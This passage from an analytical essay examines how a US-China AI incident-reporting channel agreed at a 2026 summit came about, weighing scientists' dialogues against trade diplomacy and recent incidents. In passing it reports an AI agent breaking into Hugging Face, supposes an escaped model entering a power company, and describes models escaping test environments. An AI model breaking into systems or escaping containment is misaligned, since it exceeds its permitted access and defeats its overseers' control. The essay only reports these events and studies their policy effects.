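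A speed limit of this kind is closer to the Beijing red line on self-improvement than anything in the three summit texts, and it avoids the question of how much human approval is enough. Such laws could take effect without China's signature, but they would revive the complaint that America was restricting itself unilaterally, which Trump has answered the same way all year.

### Did the scientists influence the channel?

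The incident channel resembles some of what the scientists asked for. The Venice statement included a plan for severe incidents, and the London text, five months before the summit, called for sharing information across borders. The London text's focus on misuse also fits Xi's emphasis.

The resemblance is only in the general idea, though, and neither government's text repeats a distinctive phrase from the scientists' statements. The idea of a hotline is much older than AI, and in a Brookings publication shortly before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan proposed a military one for AI incidents. If unofficial talks supplied the idea, the Brookings–Tsinghua security dialogue is at least as likely a source as the scientists' meetings. Even that is uncertain, because the Brookings–Tsinghua participants were still suggesting ways to run the official dialogue after the leaders had agreed on it.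 China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on one such discussion at Brookings in October.

The channel's negotiators also had only a weak connection to the scientists. Bessent, Greer and He had not signed any of the scientists' statements, though someone who had, such as Fu Ying or Xue Lan, may have advised the Chinese side privately. It is not known whether any official or adviser credits the scientists' dialogues with the result. The Chinese list of outcomes and Xinhua's report of Wang Yi's briefing don't mention them, but governments seldom credit their advisers in such documents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent credited Trump with directing the dialogue, though a cabinet member would probably say that in any case.

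The timing fits the other explanations better. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and two months later the American side asked for a way to report serious incidents. Fear of cyberattacks would also explain why the Americans first proposed a threshold based on national security. An escaped model that got into a power company would meet that threshold, while one that did no damage would not.

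The trade talks explain why the two governments managed to agree in September. Both leaders wanted the summit to look successful while they extended their economic arrangements, and the same officials were already meeting. In the Chinese list, the AI dialogue is the seventh of eight outcomes, after cooperation against drug trafficking and just before the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The channel was easy to add to that list because it came with no threshold, no inspections and no limits on either country's companies.

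The incident channel's modest demands also explain why Amodei's proposal was treated differently. He asked both countries to accept slower progress, and China to do so with fewer chips, while Bessent asked each side to be willing to make a phone call. The summer's incidents were frightening enough to make the call seem sensible, but nothing either leader said suggests that they frightened him into wanting to slow down.

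The scientists' influence, if there was any, probably came earlier. By 2026, Chinese and American officials could discuss a model escaping its test environment without first having to persuade each other that this was possible. The scientists had been describing such escapes to Chinese officials since 2024. But officials would also have learned that escapes were possible from the public accidents in both countries a few months before the summit.
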